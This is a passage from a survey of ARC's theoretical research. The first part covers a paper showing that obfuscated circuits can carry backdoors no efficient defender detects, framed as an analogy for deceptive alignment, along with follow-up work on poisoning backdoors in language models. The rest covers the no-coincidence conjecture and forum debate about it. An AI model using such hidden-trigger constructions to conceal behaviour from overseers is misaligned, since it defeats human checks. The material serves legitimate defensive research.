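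The paper's main negative result is that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a fast way of rewriting circuits so that no efficient test can distinguish the rewritten versions of two circuits that compute the same function. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

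The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The original f is an obfuscated circuit containing the key. After seeing x\*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at x\* and gives no efficient way to predict the output there. The backdoored f\* is an obfuscated circuit containing the punctured key and a stored output bit for x\*, the opposite of f(x\*).

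A third circuit is identical to f\* except that its stored bit is correct. It computes the same function as f, which disagrees with f\* on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. Obfuscation makes the third circuit indistinguishable from f. It is also hard to tell from f\*, because the punctured key does not help anybody tell which stored bit is correct. A polynomial-time defender therefore does barely better than guessing. With unlimited time the defender would win easily, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial in n.

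ARC doesn't expect ordinary training to produce this construction, but thinks trained networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense. A defender who had the original key could find the trigger easily, so the paper suggests studying games in which the defender learns how the function was made.

### Decision trees and the open questions

The paper also gives a defence for decision trees that involves no learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can run the tree once on the given input and reject if the leaf is too deep.

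In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches any given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, so its chance of reaching any leaf that deep is less than 1 in 1,000. If x\* reached a leaf at depth 19 or less in both f and f\*, the two paths together would test at most 38 bits. The trees would then disagree on every input that matched x\* on those bits, which is at least 1 input in 2³⁸. If ε is smaller than 1 in 2³⁸, at least one of the two leaves must be deeper. It is very likely the one in f\*, because the attacker chose f before seeing x\*.

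The authors call a defence "mechanistic" if, like this one, it uses the way a function computes its output. They prefer such defences because a substitute trained in the same way as a deceptive model might be deceptive too. But mechanistic defences may be hard to find. One possible defence is to look for logic gates that receive an unusual combination of bits, but Thomas Read, whom the authors thank, found a formula that defeats this test. The formula differs from an AND of two inputs on only one input string, but on random inputs every gate receives every combination of bits at least an eighth of the time.

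The paper leaves these problems open:

- Prove the conjecture that one-way functions give a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.
- Find a natural class with that property. The authors call this a central challenge for later research.
- Decide whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable, under reasonable hardness assumptions. Michael Kearns and Valiant had shown that nobody can learn this class efficiently if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, so a positive answer would also supply the natural example.
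- Find more mechanistic defences, or study versions of the game with different limits on the attacker or more help for the defender.

A theorist could start on the conjecture or the circuit question without knowing anything about alignment. The request for mechanistic defences is less precise, since the paper explains "mechanistic" by example and does not define it formally.

### Who has cited it

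A text search of arXiv on 4 December 2026 found three papers that cite this one. The search covered no citation index, so there may be more. Theorists and cryptographers wrote two of the three, and both papers compare ARC's definition with their own without adopting it.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), published at STOC 2025, shows how to remove backdoors without detecting them, using an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on some inputs. To add x and y, we can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the results. An attacker who has corrupted the program's answer for x and y gains nothing, because the program only runs on random-looking inputs. The paper applies similar methods to models whose correct outputs are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain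 Boolean functions.

Goldwasser and colleagues devote a full paragraph to ARC's paper, listing five differences between the two models. The table splits one of these, about who chooses what, into two rows.

| | ARC | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Exactly match a function in the class | May contain noise |
| Who chooses the distribution | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input to classify | Chance | The attacker |
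| Correctly labelled examples | None | Available in some constructions |
| Access to the model | Full description | Inputs and outputs only |
| Aim | Recover the original function's output | Give an accurate output that is essentially the same with or without a backdoor |

The other is *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), in which Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that every learning task they consider allows at least one of three things: a watermark that an owner can hide in a model, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every efficient defender. They also let the attacker choose the inputs and keep the distribution fixed, so they call the two papers' definitions "a priori incomparable". But they point out that in both papers a bounded VC dimension makes defence possible, and cryptography provides cases where it is impossible.

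Both groups therefore differ from ARC on the random trigger, the assumption that makes ARC's game winnable. An attacker who chooses the input is more natural in security. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a fraud detector for a tax authority, then sells tax evaders small changes that get their returns past the detector. ARC also considers the random trigger the weak point of its analogy, because a deceptive model would not pick its moment at random. Timing may explain the difference just as much. Both papers came out within about two months of ARC's, so the two groups presumably already had their own models. ARC and Goldwasser's group each describe the other's paper as concurrent work.

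*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) builds on the framework of Głuch and colleagues. It shows that the watermark option is unnecessary when one side has roughly the square of the other's computing resources, and it constructs an attack from a weaker cryptographic assumption. The two papers share an author, so this is only partly independent uptake, but the arXiv search found no comparable sequel to ARC's definition.

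The third citation comes from machine learning. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies attackers who can affect a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those labels installs a backdoor, the training procedure must have learned the rule that identifies triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples could rerun it and learn the rule too. In tests on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, but did no better than chance when it depended on secret weights for all 16.

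Kaneko describes ARC's paper as "closest to our theory" and restates two of its theorems, one on PAC learning and one on circuits, but Kaneko's proofs rely on neither. Kaneko cites the circuit theorem to show that ARC's attacker can write an obfuscated function directly, which an attacker who only supplies labels cannot do. Kaneko also assumes that the defender has a supply of correctly labelled triggers, which ARC's defender lacks.

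None of the three papers mentions ARC's open questions where it discusses ARC's work. Those passages explain how each paper's setting differs from ARC's, but none gives a partial result on a problem that ARC posed.

None of the three comes from alignment researchers either, but the search did not target alignment researchers, many of whom publish on forums. ARC posted its account of the paper on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Hilton (2024) presented the work in a talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, to listeners he expected to know about deceptive alignment already. At least one reader of the post went on to read the paper and put notes on both online, titled *backdoors and deceptive alignment*.

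## February 2025: the no-coincidence conjecture put to complexity theorists

The backdoor paper contained theorems that other groups could compare with their own results. ARC's next appeal to theorists was a single unproved conjecture. Neyman published it on ARC's website in February 2025 as *A computational no-coincidence principle*, and explained why he thought complexity theorists should find it "really compelling and deep".

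### Gowers and the digits of π

The conjecture is an attempt to make precise a remark by Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asked why mathematicians are almost certain of some unproved statements. One of his examples is that π is a normal number, which means that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would if the digits were random. Each digit should appear a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth, and so on. Mathematicians widely believe this, although nobody can even rule out that every digit of π is 0 or 1 from some point on.

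Gowers argues that if the digits of π were biased, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and almost every reason he can imagine would have made it visible within the first million digits. People have computed 62.8 trillion digits and found no sign of bias. His claim that a bias would need a reason relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

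For example, e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. Most numbers built this way from π, e and square roots are nowhere near an integer. Number theorists can explain this apparent coincidence by expanding e^(π√163) as a series that begins with the integer 640320³ + 744 and whose later terms are all tiny.

The reason need not be a proof. ARC gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, which is that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this but can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The principle therefore suited ARC, which was looking for a theory of heuristic arguments.

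Gowers applies his principle only to sufficiently natural statements, and deciding which statements are natural takes mathematical judgement. A formal version instead needs a criterion that theorists can calculate. ARC therefore chose a property so improbable that we would not expect even one large circuit to have it by chance.

### The statement

A reversible circuit has as many output bits as input bits, and none of its gates sends two different inputs to the same output. An AND gate is not reversible, because three of its four inputs give 0. The Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit if the first two are both 1, is reversible because applying it twice restores the original bits.

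ARC considers reversible circuits that take 3n bits to 3n bits. Such a circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is some π that makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
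- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

ARC doubts that the method of picking a random circuit matters much, as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its bits thoroughly. It suggests n² layers of gates as a concrete choice. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three and applies to each group a gate chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits. ARC also believes that π need not be much longer than a description of C.

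Strictly speaking, V cannot reject a random circuit that has P. De Bona, a computer scientist, asked whether the 99 per cent should refer only to circuits without P. Hilton replied that the two versions are equivalent if only a tiny fraction of random circuits have P, and that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture otherwise.

### How improbable P is

Suppose n is 10, so C has 30 input bits and 30 output bits. Fixing the last ten input bits at 0 leaves 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million. If C behaved like a random permutation of the 30-bit strings, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and C has property P only if there are none. The chance of that is about (1 − 1/1024) to the power of 1,048,576, which is about e^(−1024), or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n, the same calculation gives e^(−2ⁿ).

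Real circuits have P more often than this, because some have it for an obvious reason. For example, a row of NOT gates, one on each of the 3n wires, turns the final zeros into ones. ARC points out that there are only exponentially many circuits of polynomial size, so if even one of them has P, the true fraction with P is far larger than e^(−2ⁿ).

The 99 per cent clause requires much less than perfect randomness. If any two outputs of a random circuit were independent, Chebyshev's inequality would limit the chance of P to 1 in 2ⁿ. Neyman guessed that the fraction of circuits with P is exponentially small but had not worked out the mathematics. Dunbar and Aaronson think a theorem by Gay and colleagues about random reversible circuits shows that P is rare.

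When n is 20, the probability of P holding by chance, e^(−2ⁿ), is about 2^(−1,500,000), whereas ARC's suggested distribution contains fewer than 2^240,000 circuits. If P came about only by chance, we would expect none of them to have it, so Gowers's principle implies that any circuit with P has it for a reason. The argument doesn't work when n is 10, because the distribution then contains more than 2^15,000 circuits and e^(−1024) is about 2^(−1,477), so we would expect many circuits to have P by luck. This doesn't undermine the conjecture, which concerns what happens as n grows.

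### The versions that ARC gave up

ARC arrived at reversible circuits in 2023 but did not publish the conjecture for more than a year. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and had volunteered to write up its key questions, recalls in *obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025) that many of them were not written down anywhere. Talking about them did not always make their importance clear either. In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob (2025) describes a three-month placement at ARC the previous spring. Christiano seems to have explained the formal setting then, but Vaintrob did not see why it mattered until a conversation with Aaronson in 2025.

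A version of the conjecture was nevertheless circulating before ARC published its own. The working notes *refuting NCP* (Westover, 2025), online by January, state almost the same conjecture about reversible circuits. It concerns strings that start with n zeros instead of ending with them, and its 1 per cent limit applies only to circuits without the property, as De Bona later suggested.

ARC had first tried the idea on triangles in random graphs. Each graph has three groups of n vertices, and each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability 1/√n. On average the graph has about n^1.5 triangles, with a standard deviation of roughly n^0.75. ARC counted a graph as an outrageous coincidence if it had at least n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε > 0, which is more than n standard deviations above the average. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, then for large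 n we would not expect any of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs to have that many.

The verifier for this problem had to run in time proportional to the number of edges, because a verifier allowed any polynomial running time could count the triangles. For every graph with too many triangles, there had to be an advice string that the verifier would accept, and the probability that a random graph had such a string had to tend to zero.

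A short argument shows that this version is true. When n is 100 million, a random graph has about 10¹² edges between the first two groups and about 10¹² triangles. Each triangle contains exactly one of those edges, so each edge belongs to one triangle on average. If another graph has 10¹⁴ triangles and the usual number of edges, some edge must belong to at least 100 triangles. The advice string can specify that edge, and the verifier can quickly count its triangles. The chance that a random graph has any such edge is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If a graph has far more edges than usual, the verifier can accept it for that reason alone.

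Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result from triangles to polygons with more sides and to permanents. Permanents are #P-hard to compute, but the principle was not hard to establish for them. ARC decided that these settings were not rich enough to be interesting. The later conjecture also has a difficulty that these settings lack. Evidence for a surplus of triangles can be a list of some of the triangles, but P holds when no input of a certain kind exists, so there is no example to list. Westover noticed this about a variant of the triangle problem, which had "NP vibes not coNP vibes".

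ARC turned to circuits because they can express a lot of mathematics. Even Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, can be written as a statement about a family of circuits. In the earliest circuit version of the no-coincidence conjecture, a circuit C mapped n bits to one bit, and the coincidence was that C output 1 on every input.

A verifier can pass that test without advice by running C on seven inputs and accepting if every output is 1. It is certain to accept a circuit that always outputs 1, and it accepts a random function with probability 1 in 128, which is below 1 per cent.

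The circuits themselves also posed a problem, because they do not behave like random functions. If two inputs to a layered circuit produce the same bits at some layer, they produce the same bits at every layer after it. Gates such as AND keep merging inputs in this way. ARC notes that most random circuits with enough layers always output 0 or always output 1, whatever the input. It is therefore no coincidence when such a circuit outputs 1 every time.

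ARC next tried circuits C that map 2n bits to n bits, with the property that C never outputs n zeros. The verifier that only runs C on a few inputs fails here. If C behaved like a random function, about 2ⁿ of its 2²ⁿ inputs would give n zeros, but finding one would take about 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. But these circuits also merge inputs. A deep circuit that ignores its input always outputs the same string, which is very unlikely to be n zeros, so most such circuits would have the property.

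ARC settled on reversible gates because they never merge two inputs. The output must then be as long as the input, so the conjecture concerns only the last n bits of each. As in the previous version, there are 2²ⁿ inputs, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of a hit.

### Why 99 per cent is much weaker than 100

If V had to reject every circuit without P, instead of nearly all random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Deciding whether a circuit has P is in coNP, because a single input can show that it does not, and is also coNP-hard. If a verifier never made a mistake about P, every problem in coNP would therefore have short, checkable proofs.

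ARC does not believe that NP equals coNP either, but its conjecture could still be true if they differ, because V may wrongly accept some circuits as long as they are rare. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and has no visible structure in the other 2n. The first n bits make no difference to P, so only 2ⁿ inputs matter, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making P false. When n is 10, there are 1,024 such inputs, and the probability that none of them makes P false is about 1/e, or 37 per cent.

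A perfect verifier would have to separate the 37 per cent of these circuits that have P from the 63 per cent that don't. ARC's verifier can accept all of them on the evidence that ten wires do nothing, which is true of almost no random circuit. It only has to recognise structure that *could* lead to P, without establishing that P holds.

Neyman called the 99 per cent figure a "kind-of lazy way" to avoid deciding how the error rate should depend on n. He suspected that V could limit its wrong acceptances to an exponentially small fraction of random circuits. Alternatively, one might require any chosen error rate ε and let π become longer, or V slower, as ε shrinks.

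If the verifier's running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε) as its error rate ε shrank, NP would equal coNP. There are fewer than 2^s circuits that take s bits to describe, so if all of them are equally likely, a verifier with ε below 2^(−s) can make no mistakes, and it would still run in polynomial time. Neyman thought the running time might instead be exponential in 1/ε. He also thought it unlikely that anyone would find an easy proof that ARC's conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP.

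If NP equals coNP, a perfect verifier for the property P exists, and this verifier satisfies ARC's conjecture as long as P is rare. Disproving the conjecture outright would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that the complexity classes P and NP differ too. Whether P equals NP is the most famous open question in the field, so a theorist who thinks ARC is wrong can realistically hope only to show that the conjecture fails under some unproved assumption, such as one from cryptography.

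### The reduction and its mistake

In a footnote, ARC supports the claim of coNP-hardness with a reduction from Circuit-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a circuit has a satisfying assignment. The footnote contains a mistake.

Let C be an ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit. ARC defines a reversible map C′ on three blocks of n bits, called x, y and z. C′ flips every bit of z if C(x) is 0 and changes nothing if C(x) is 1. The block y only pads the input to 3n bits. ARC concludes in the footnote that C′ has property P if and only if C is satisfiable.

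The last word should be "unsatisfiable". P concerns inputs that end in n zeros, meaning every bit of z is 0. If some x satisfies C, then for that x, C′ leaves z unchanged, so the output also ends in n zeros and P fails. If no x satisfies C, then C′ always turns those zeros into ones, so P holds.

For example, the bits 101 satisfy the small circuit used earlier to explain NP, so C′ sends 101 000 000 to itself, and P fails. Adding the two further conditions makes that circuit unsatisfiable, so C′ changes the final 000 to 111 whatever the first three bits are, and P holds.

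The footnote must be wrong for another reason. Circuit-SAT is NP-hard, and deciding whether a circuit has P is in coNP. If C′ had P exactly when C was satisfiable, every problem in NP would also be in coNP, and ARC's two-line argument would prove that NP = coNP. The corrected reduction shows what ARC wanted, because deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is coNP-hard.

The footnote also leaves out how to build C′ from reversible gates, and only describes what C′ does. Computing C(x) reversibly usually requires spare bits (ancillas) that start at 0, and a reduction has to account for what happens to them. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, dealt with a similar difficulty. If we ignore the ancillas, deciding whether two reversible circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete by a well-known result on ordinary circuits. To prove the same when the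 ancillas are taken into account, Jordan needed a deeper theorem, due to Barrington.

P allows a simpler solution because it concerns only inputs that end in n zeros. If we choose n larger than the number of gates in C, those n bits can serve as the ancillas. The reversible circuit uses them to compute C(x), writes the negation of C(x) into an unused ancilla, and then runs the computation backwards to reset the others to 0. The last n bits are then all 0 exactly when C(x) is 1, so the reversible circuit has P exactly when C is unsatisfiable.

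### ARC's case to theorists

One of the three reasons Neyman gave complexity theorists to take an interest was the conjecture's relation to NP = coNP. As far as ARC knew, nobody had proposed weakening NP = coNP in this way, which Neyman considered natural. Theorists often study versions of hard problems in which an algorithm only has to succeed on most inputs. ARC's conjecture relaxes only one side of the task, since V must accept every circuit with property P but only has to reject most random circuits.

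Neyman also argued that the verifier would be valuable in itself. V would check whether a string made P plausible, much as a proof checker checks whether a string proves P, so finding it would be a step towards the theory of heuristic arguments that ARC had wanted since 2022. However, ARC concedes in a footnote that some verifier might satisfy both conditions using advice strings that can't naturally be interpreted as describing a circuit's structure, in which case a theorist could prove the conjecture without learning anything about heuristic arguments.

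His remaining reason was that ARC believes the conjecture on unusual grounds, namely the intuition behind Gowers's principle. Work on the conjecture would therefore apply complexity theory to a question in the philosophy of mathematics.

Gowers had already made that connection, but in support of what most theorists believe. He extended his principle to say that apparent miracles also need a reason, and applied it to whether P equals NP. If P equalled NP, the fact that we can check a factorisation by multiplying would guarantee a fast way to find the factors. Gowers thinks this would be miraculous and would very probably have no explanation, so he concludes that P and NP are very probably different. ARC uses a similar intuition to argue that short evidence always exists for a certain coNP-hard property, a claim closer to those theorists usually doubt.

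Vaintrob raised the concern that a surprising property might hold for a reason nobody could detect without knowing a secret code. Cryptography can disguise a circuit's structure in this way, but that alone doesn't refute the conjecture, because V doesn't have to discover the reason. Suppose somebody takes a circuit that clearly has P and obfuscates it, as the attacker does in ARC's backdoor paper. The advice string can contain the original circuit, the evidence that it has P and the random choices that the obfuscator made. V can then repeat the obfuscation and check that it gets the same result. To refute the conjecture, a theorist needs circuits for which no short evidence exists, even for someone who knows how they were made.

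### Reasons to stay away

ARC's post also gives a theorist several reasons not to spend time on the conjecture. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so nobody could prove it from them. A proof would have to show that circuits never have P by pure luck, and ARC expects this to be impossible to show, even though such luck is incredibly implausible. A disproof would also separate NP from coNP, so a theorist has little prospect of settling the question either way.

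ARC's answer is that someone could realistically find a particular V that very likely works, even if nobody could ever prove that it does. Cryptographers similarly rely on ciphers that nobody has proved secure but that many people have tried to break. Theorists could test candidate verifiers the same way, by looking for circuits with P that a candidate fails to accept. But ARC did not publish a candidate for them to test.

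ARC also says that it is "not wedded" to this formulation and would revise it if a verifier made it trivial, perhaps by running the circuit on well-chosen inputs. It thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false. This is candid, and the same thing had already happened with triangles. It also means a theorist could prove the conjecture as stated and then find that ARC wanted something else. In its defence, ARC says it mainly cares about the informal claim that a circuit with a very surprising property has some internal structure that explains it. But nobody can prove an informal claim, and ARC's post offers no prize for proving the formal one.

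When ARC published the conjecture, it had not worked on the problem directly for a while. It had also closed its earlier matrix contest after dropping the requirement that motivated the contest, so theorists who remembered this might have wondered whether ARC still needed an answer to the conjecture. ARC said it did, because its belief that trained networks have explanations rests partly on the same intuition as the conjecture. A disproof might lead ARC to change its research direction, unless the conjecture was false only because of how ARC had worded it.

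In 2025 ARC was still prepared to treat some logical facts as brute regularities. In 2026 someone who had recently returned to ARC commented below Matolcsi's post that ARC no longer allows for facts without an explanation in a purely computational system. The conjecture is therefore at least as relevant to ARC's programme as when Neyman published it, even though ARC has put its own effort elsewhere.

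According to Neyman, many theorists also think the conjecture is false. He considered this part of its appeal and called the statement "spicy". When a reader asked how he knew, he cited his time in Columbia's theory group and conversations with "a few TCS professors", but he did not name them or report their arguments. The theorists may have been reacting only to the conjecture's resemblance to NP = coNP, a resemblance ARC considers misleading.

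ARC has some experimental evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reported that every small reversible circuit with P that ARC looked at had very obvious structure that accounted for P. Vaintrob understood that Matolcsi had sampled circuits by brute force and found that simple surprising properties usually had explanations. Neither man gave the number or size of the circuits, and a reason is easiest to spot when a circuit has only a few gates. Neyman acknowledged that the experiments do not show what happens as circuits get larger, which is the only case the conjecture is about.

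## 2025: replies on forums and personal sites

Most public replies to the conjecture came from LessWrong readers, and Hilton and Neyman answered many of them there. One set of attempts to refute the conjecture predates ARC's post.

### Westover's attempted refutations

In January 2025 Alek Westover was looking for counterexamples in the working notes that already contained a version of the conjecture. A friend, whom he calls N and describes as an expert in complexity theory, thought ARC's idea sounded like an attempt to prove something much bigger, apparently that NP equals coNP. Westover had some sympathy with this view. He expected the principle to hold for many systems for "dumb reasons", but not in general.

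He began with random logical formulas, which are lists of clauses that each restrict a few variables. He expected a random formula with about four clauses per variable to be satisfiable, so an unsatisfiable one looks like a coincidence that a verifier should be able to recognise. With many more clauses, nearly every formula is unsatisfiable, but the known kinds of proof that a particular formula is unsatisfiable are usually exponentially long.

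Someone called Jacob, presumably Hilton, told him that these examples didn't qualify, because being rare is not enough. A random formula can be unsatisfiable by chance, for instance if eight clauses happen to use the same three variables and rule out all eight combinations of their values. There are so many formulas that this must happen to some of them, and Gowers's principle doesn't imply that there is a reason in each case. A coincidence is outrageous only if, according to a heuristic estimate, it is too improbable to happen even once in the whole family.

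This puzzled Westover, because if such an estimate is correct, nothing in the family has the property and the conjecture is trivially true. The interesting families are those where the estimate is wrong for a few members, such as a row of NOT gates. Westover said his first attempts "don't count" and tried other settings, but found no refutation.

He also questioned ARC's triangle problem, in which the verifier has only enough time to read the list of edges. He pointed out that one can count triangles without advice by checking every pair of neighbours at each vertex. Ignoring logarithms, this takes about n² steps, which is far fewer than the n³ needed to try all triples but more than the limit of about n^1.5 in the version ARC published.

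On his home page, as of January 2026, Westover wrote that he was working on AI safety at ARC and had recently graduated from MIT. He listed three papers at ITCS 2025, so he knew the field well. He didn't say when he joined ARC. In the notes, he writes about ARC as if from outside, but he had already read Hilton's account of the triangle problem and was discussing it with Hilton. The notes are therefore weak evidence of independent academic interest, whether or not he worked at ARC when he wrote them.

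### Must a coincidence have a reason?

One reader on LessWrong called Gowers's general principle "almost certainly false" and saw no reason to expect ARC's version to do better. The reader pointed out that some patterns last a very long time before they break. For example, the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x, is too high for every x that anyone has checked, but mathematicians have proved that it is sometimes too low, probably for the first time near 10³¹⁶. The reader also cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some statements have short proofs in one formal system but only astronomically long ones in a weaker system. Given both facts, the reader thought it would be an enormous coincidence if the explanations of long-lasting patterns were always short enough to write down.

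Hilton repeated ARC's point that a reason need not be a proof. He also recommended a paper by John Conway, who calls a statement "probvious" if there is a convincing heuristic argument for it. The formal conjecture does not mention any proof system, and V does not have to read the advice string as a proof.

The reader doubted that this helped, because any system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel statements, which would look like coincidences. The reader also cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that running a simple program is often the only way to learn what it will do. If we pick an arbitrary program and it has not stopped after 15,000 steps, the best explanation may be that we ran it and it didn't stop. On this view, the principle seems to work only because mathematicians study unusually well-behaved objects such as π.

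Hilton answered by counting possibilities instead of relying on mathematicians' taste. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility, there are 1,024 of them, and an event with a probability of 1 per cent should happen in about ten. None of those ten needs a reason, because they are not improbable enough to count as outrageous. The same distinction ruled out Westover's formulas, and it covers most examples of arbitrary programs too.

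Gödel statements are a more serious threat, but they don't produce an obvious counterexample. Suppose we write a program that searches a formal theory for a contradiction, and turn it into a reversible circuit using ARC's construction C′. The circuit has property P exactly when there is no contradiction for it to find, and there might be no short proof of that. But C′ leaves two thirds of its wires unchanged, so V can accept the circuit on that evidence alone. A counterexample of this kind would have to hide all such structure, even from a verifier with advice, and the reader did not suggest how to build one.

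Another reader thought that nobody could ever prove a counterexample, because a counterexample has to be an infinite family of circuits, and a finite proof that they all have P could serve as the advice string for every circuit in the family. Neyman replied that this rules out only constructive disproofs, since someone might show that every verifier misses some circuit with P, without identifying the circuit.

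Another question was whether the no-coincidence principle is just the philosophical problem of induction. Hilton thought the two were related but distinct. If 11 per cent of the first million digits of π were 3s, induction would lead us to expect an excess of 3s in later digits too. The principle implies only that the excess has a reason, which may or may not imply that it will continue.

### Corrections to the statement

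Another reader had also asked De Bona's question about the 99 per cent clause, imagining a way of choosing random circuits so that exactly 1 per cent have P. V must accept all of those, so to reject 99 per cent it would have to reject every circuit without P. Its task would then be as hard as in the version equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC answered that it was interested in natural distributions, in which it expected circuits with P to be exceptionally rare.

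The same reader noticed a problem with circuits made only of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate changes a bit only if two other bits are 1, so these circuits map the all-zeros string to itself. That input and its output both end in n zeros, so no such circuit has P, however deep it is. A verifier that rejects everything therefore satisfies the conjecture.

In the thread, ARC does not respond to this point. ARC's suggested distribution avoids the problem, because only one in eight of the gates it draws from sends 000 to itself. But the choice of gates evidently matters, as well as the depth ARC asked for.

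### De Bona's amplification

The most substantial reply was Glauber De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, posted in March 2025, which builds on the 99 per cent clause. De Bona aims to show that if the conjecture is true, a much stronger version is true too. He starts from a slightly weaker statement, in which V only has to reject 99 per cent of the random circuits that lack P. Under an extra assumption, he replaces 99 per cent with 1 − ε for any ε above 0.

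Suppose V₀ is a verifier that satisfies the weakened conjecture. Call a circuit a false positive if it lacks P but V₀ accepts it with some advice string. At most 1 per cent of the circuits without P are false positives. De Bona builds a stricter verifier, V₁, as follows:

1. Deciding whether a circuit C is a false positive is a problem in NP. The evidence is an advice string that V₀ accepts, together with an input that shows P fails.
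2. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-hard, so some polynomial-time reduction f turns C into another circuit, f(C), which lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.
3. If C has P, it is not a false positive. Then f(C) has P too, and V₀ accepts f(C) with the right advice.
4. V₁ receives two advice strings. It accepts C only if V₀ accepts C with one of them and f(C) with the other, so it still accepts every circuit that has P.
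5. If C is a false positive of V₀, then f(C) lacks P. V₁ therefore accepts C only if f(C) is a false positive of V₀ as well.

The extra test does not help if f maps every false positive to another false positive. De Bona's assumption, Reduction-Regularity, is meant to rule this out. It applies to every NP problem L whose yes-instances all lack P and make up at most 1 per cent of the circuits that lack P. Each such L must have a reduction that sends at least a fixed fraction δ > 0 of the random circuits in L to circuits outside L.

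Each round of the construction then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ. If δ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce an error rate of 1 per cent to about 1 in 100,000. If δ is 0.1, reducing the same rate to 1 in a million takes 88 rounds. The same argument strengthens the original conjecture, but V can never reject a circuit that has P, so the fraction of circuits it rejects can only approach the fraction that lack P.

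V₁ may be much slower than V₀, because it has to run V₀ on f(C), which may be much longer than C. Suppose f squares the length of a circuit and V₀ takes s³ steps on a circuit of length s. After one round the verifier takes about s⁶ steps, after two s¹², and after ten s³⁰⁷². The running time is still polynomial for any fixed ε, but if δ is one-half, the exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε. De Bona therefore gives a bound that is exponential in 1/ε.

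He acknowledges that even this may be optimistic, since later reductions might be less efficient than earlier ones. Reductions usually write out a verifier's whole computation as a circuit, so a slower verifier results in a longer f(C). Each round would then roughly square the exponent, taking it from 3 to 9, 81 and 6,561.

Hilton thought the amplified version was plausible. If De Bona could prove it without an extra assumption, Hilton's confidence in the principle would not fall much, and it would be useful to know how the cost depends on ε. But he did not see why Reduction-Regularity should be true.

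De Bona considered it quite reasonable and suggested that experiments might support it. He recognised that f might preserve whatever structure had caused V₀'s false positive, but argued that reducing through another problem, such as formula satisfiability, would probably remove it. But a reduction also adds structure of its own. ARC's reduction produces circuits that leave 2n wires unchanged, and ARC wants V to accept a circuit on evidence that as few as n wires are unchanged. Such a verifier would accept every circuit that this reduction produces, so the extra test would remove no false positives.

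Other standard reductions have a similar problem. A verifier could accept any circuit that a short program can quickly generate from a string much shorter than the circuit, because random circuits almost never have such a description. The output of a standard reduction does have one, namely the reduction and its input. Reduction-Regularity therefore needs either an unusual reduction or a V₀ that ignores this kind of evidence.

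De Bona also considered the stronger assumption that f sends a fraction δ of the false positives to circuits that the original V₀ rejects. Each round could then use V₀ for its extra test instead of the latest and slowest verifier, so the running times would add up instead of compounding. If the reductions also stayed equally fast, the total running time would grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). Neyman pointed out that this would make ARC's conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. De Bona replied that keeping the reductions equally fast was "quite optimistic". Anyone who believes ARC's conjecture but doubts that NP equals coNP has to reject one of his two premises. De Bona was inclined to think the conjecture false.

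De Bona's post is a partial result by the grades used here, since it proves a related statement under an assumption. Whether it also counts as academic uptake depends on his position. He wrote in his LessWrong introduction that he had left a job as an assistant professor, at a university he did not name, to do independent research on artificial general intelligence and alignment. Because he worked on ARC's problem after leaving academia, the post does not show that the conjecture had reached a university department.

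### Forum readers as referees

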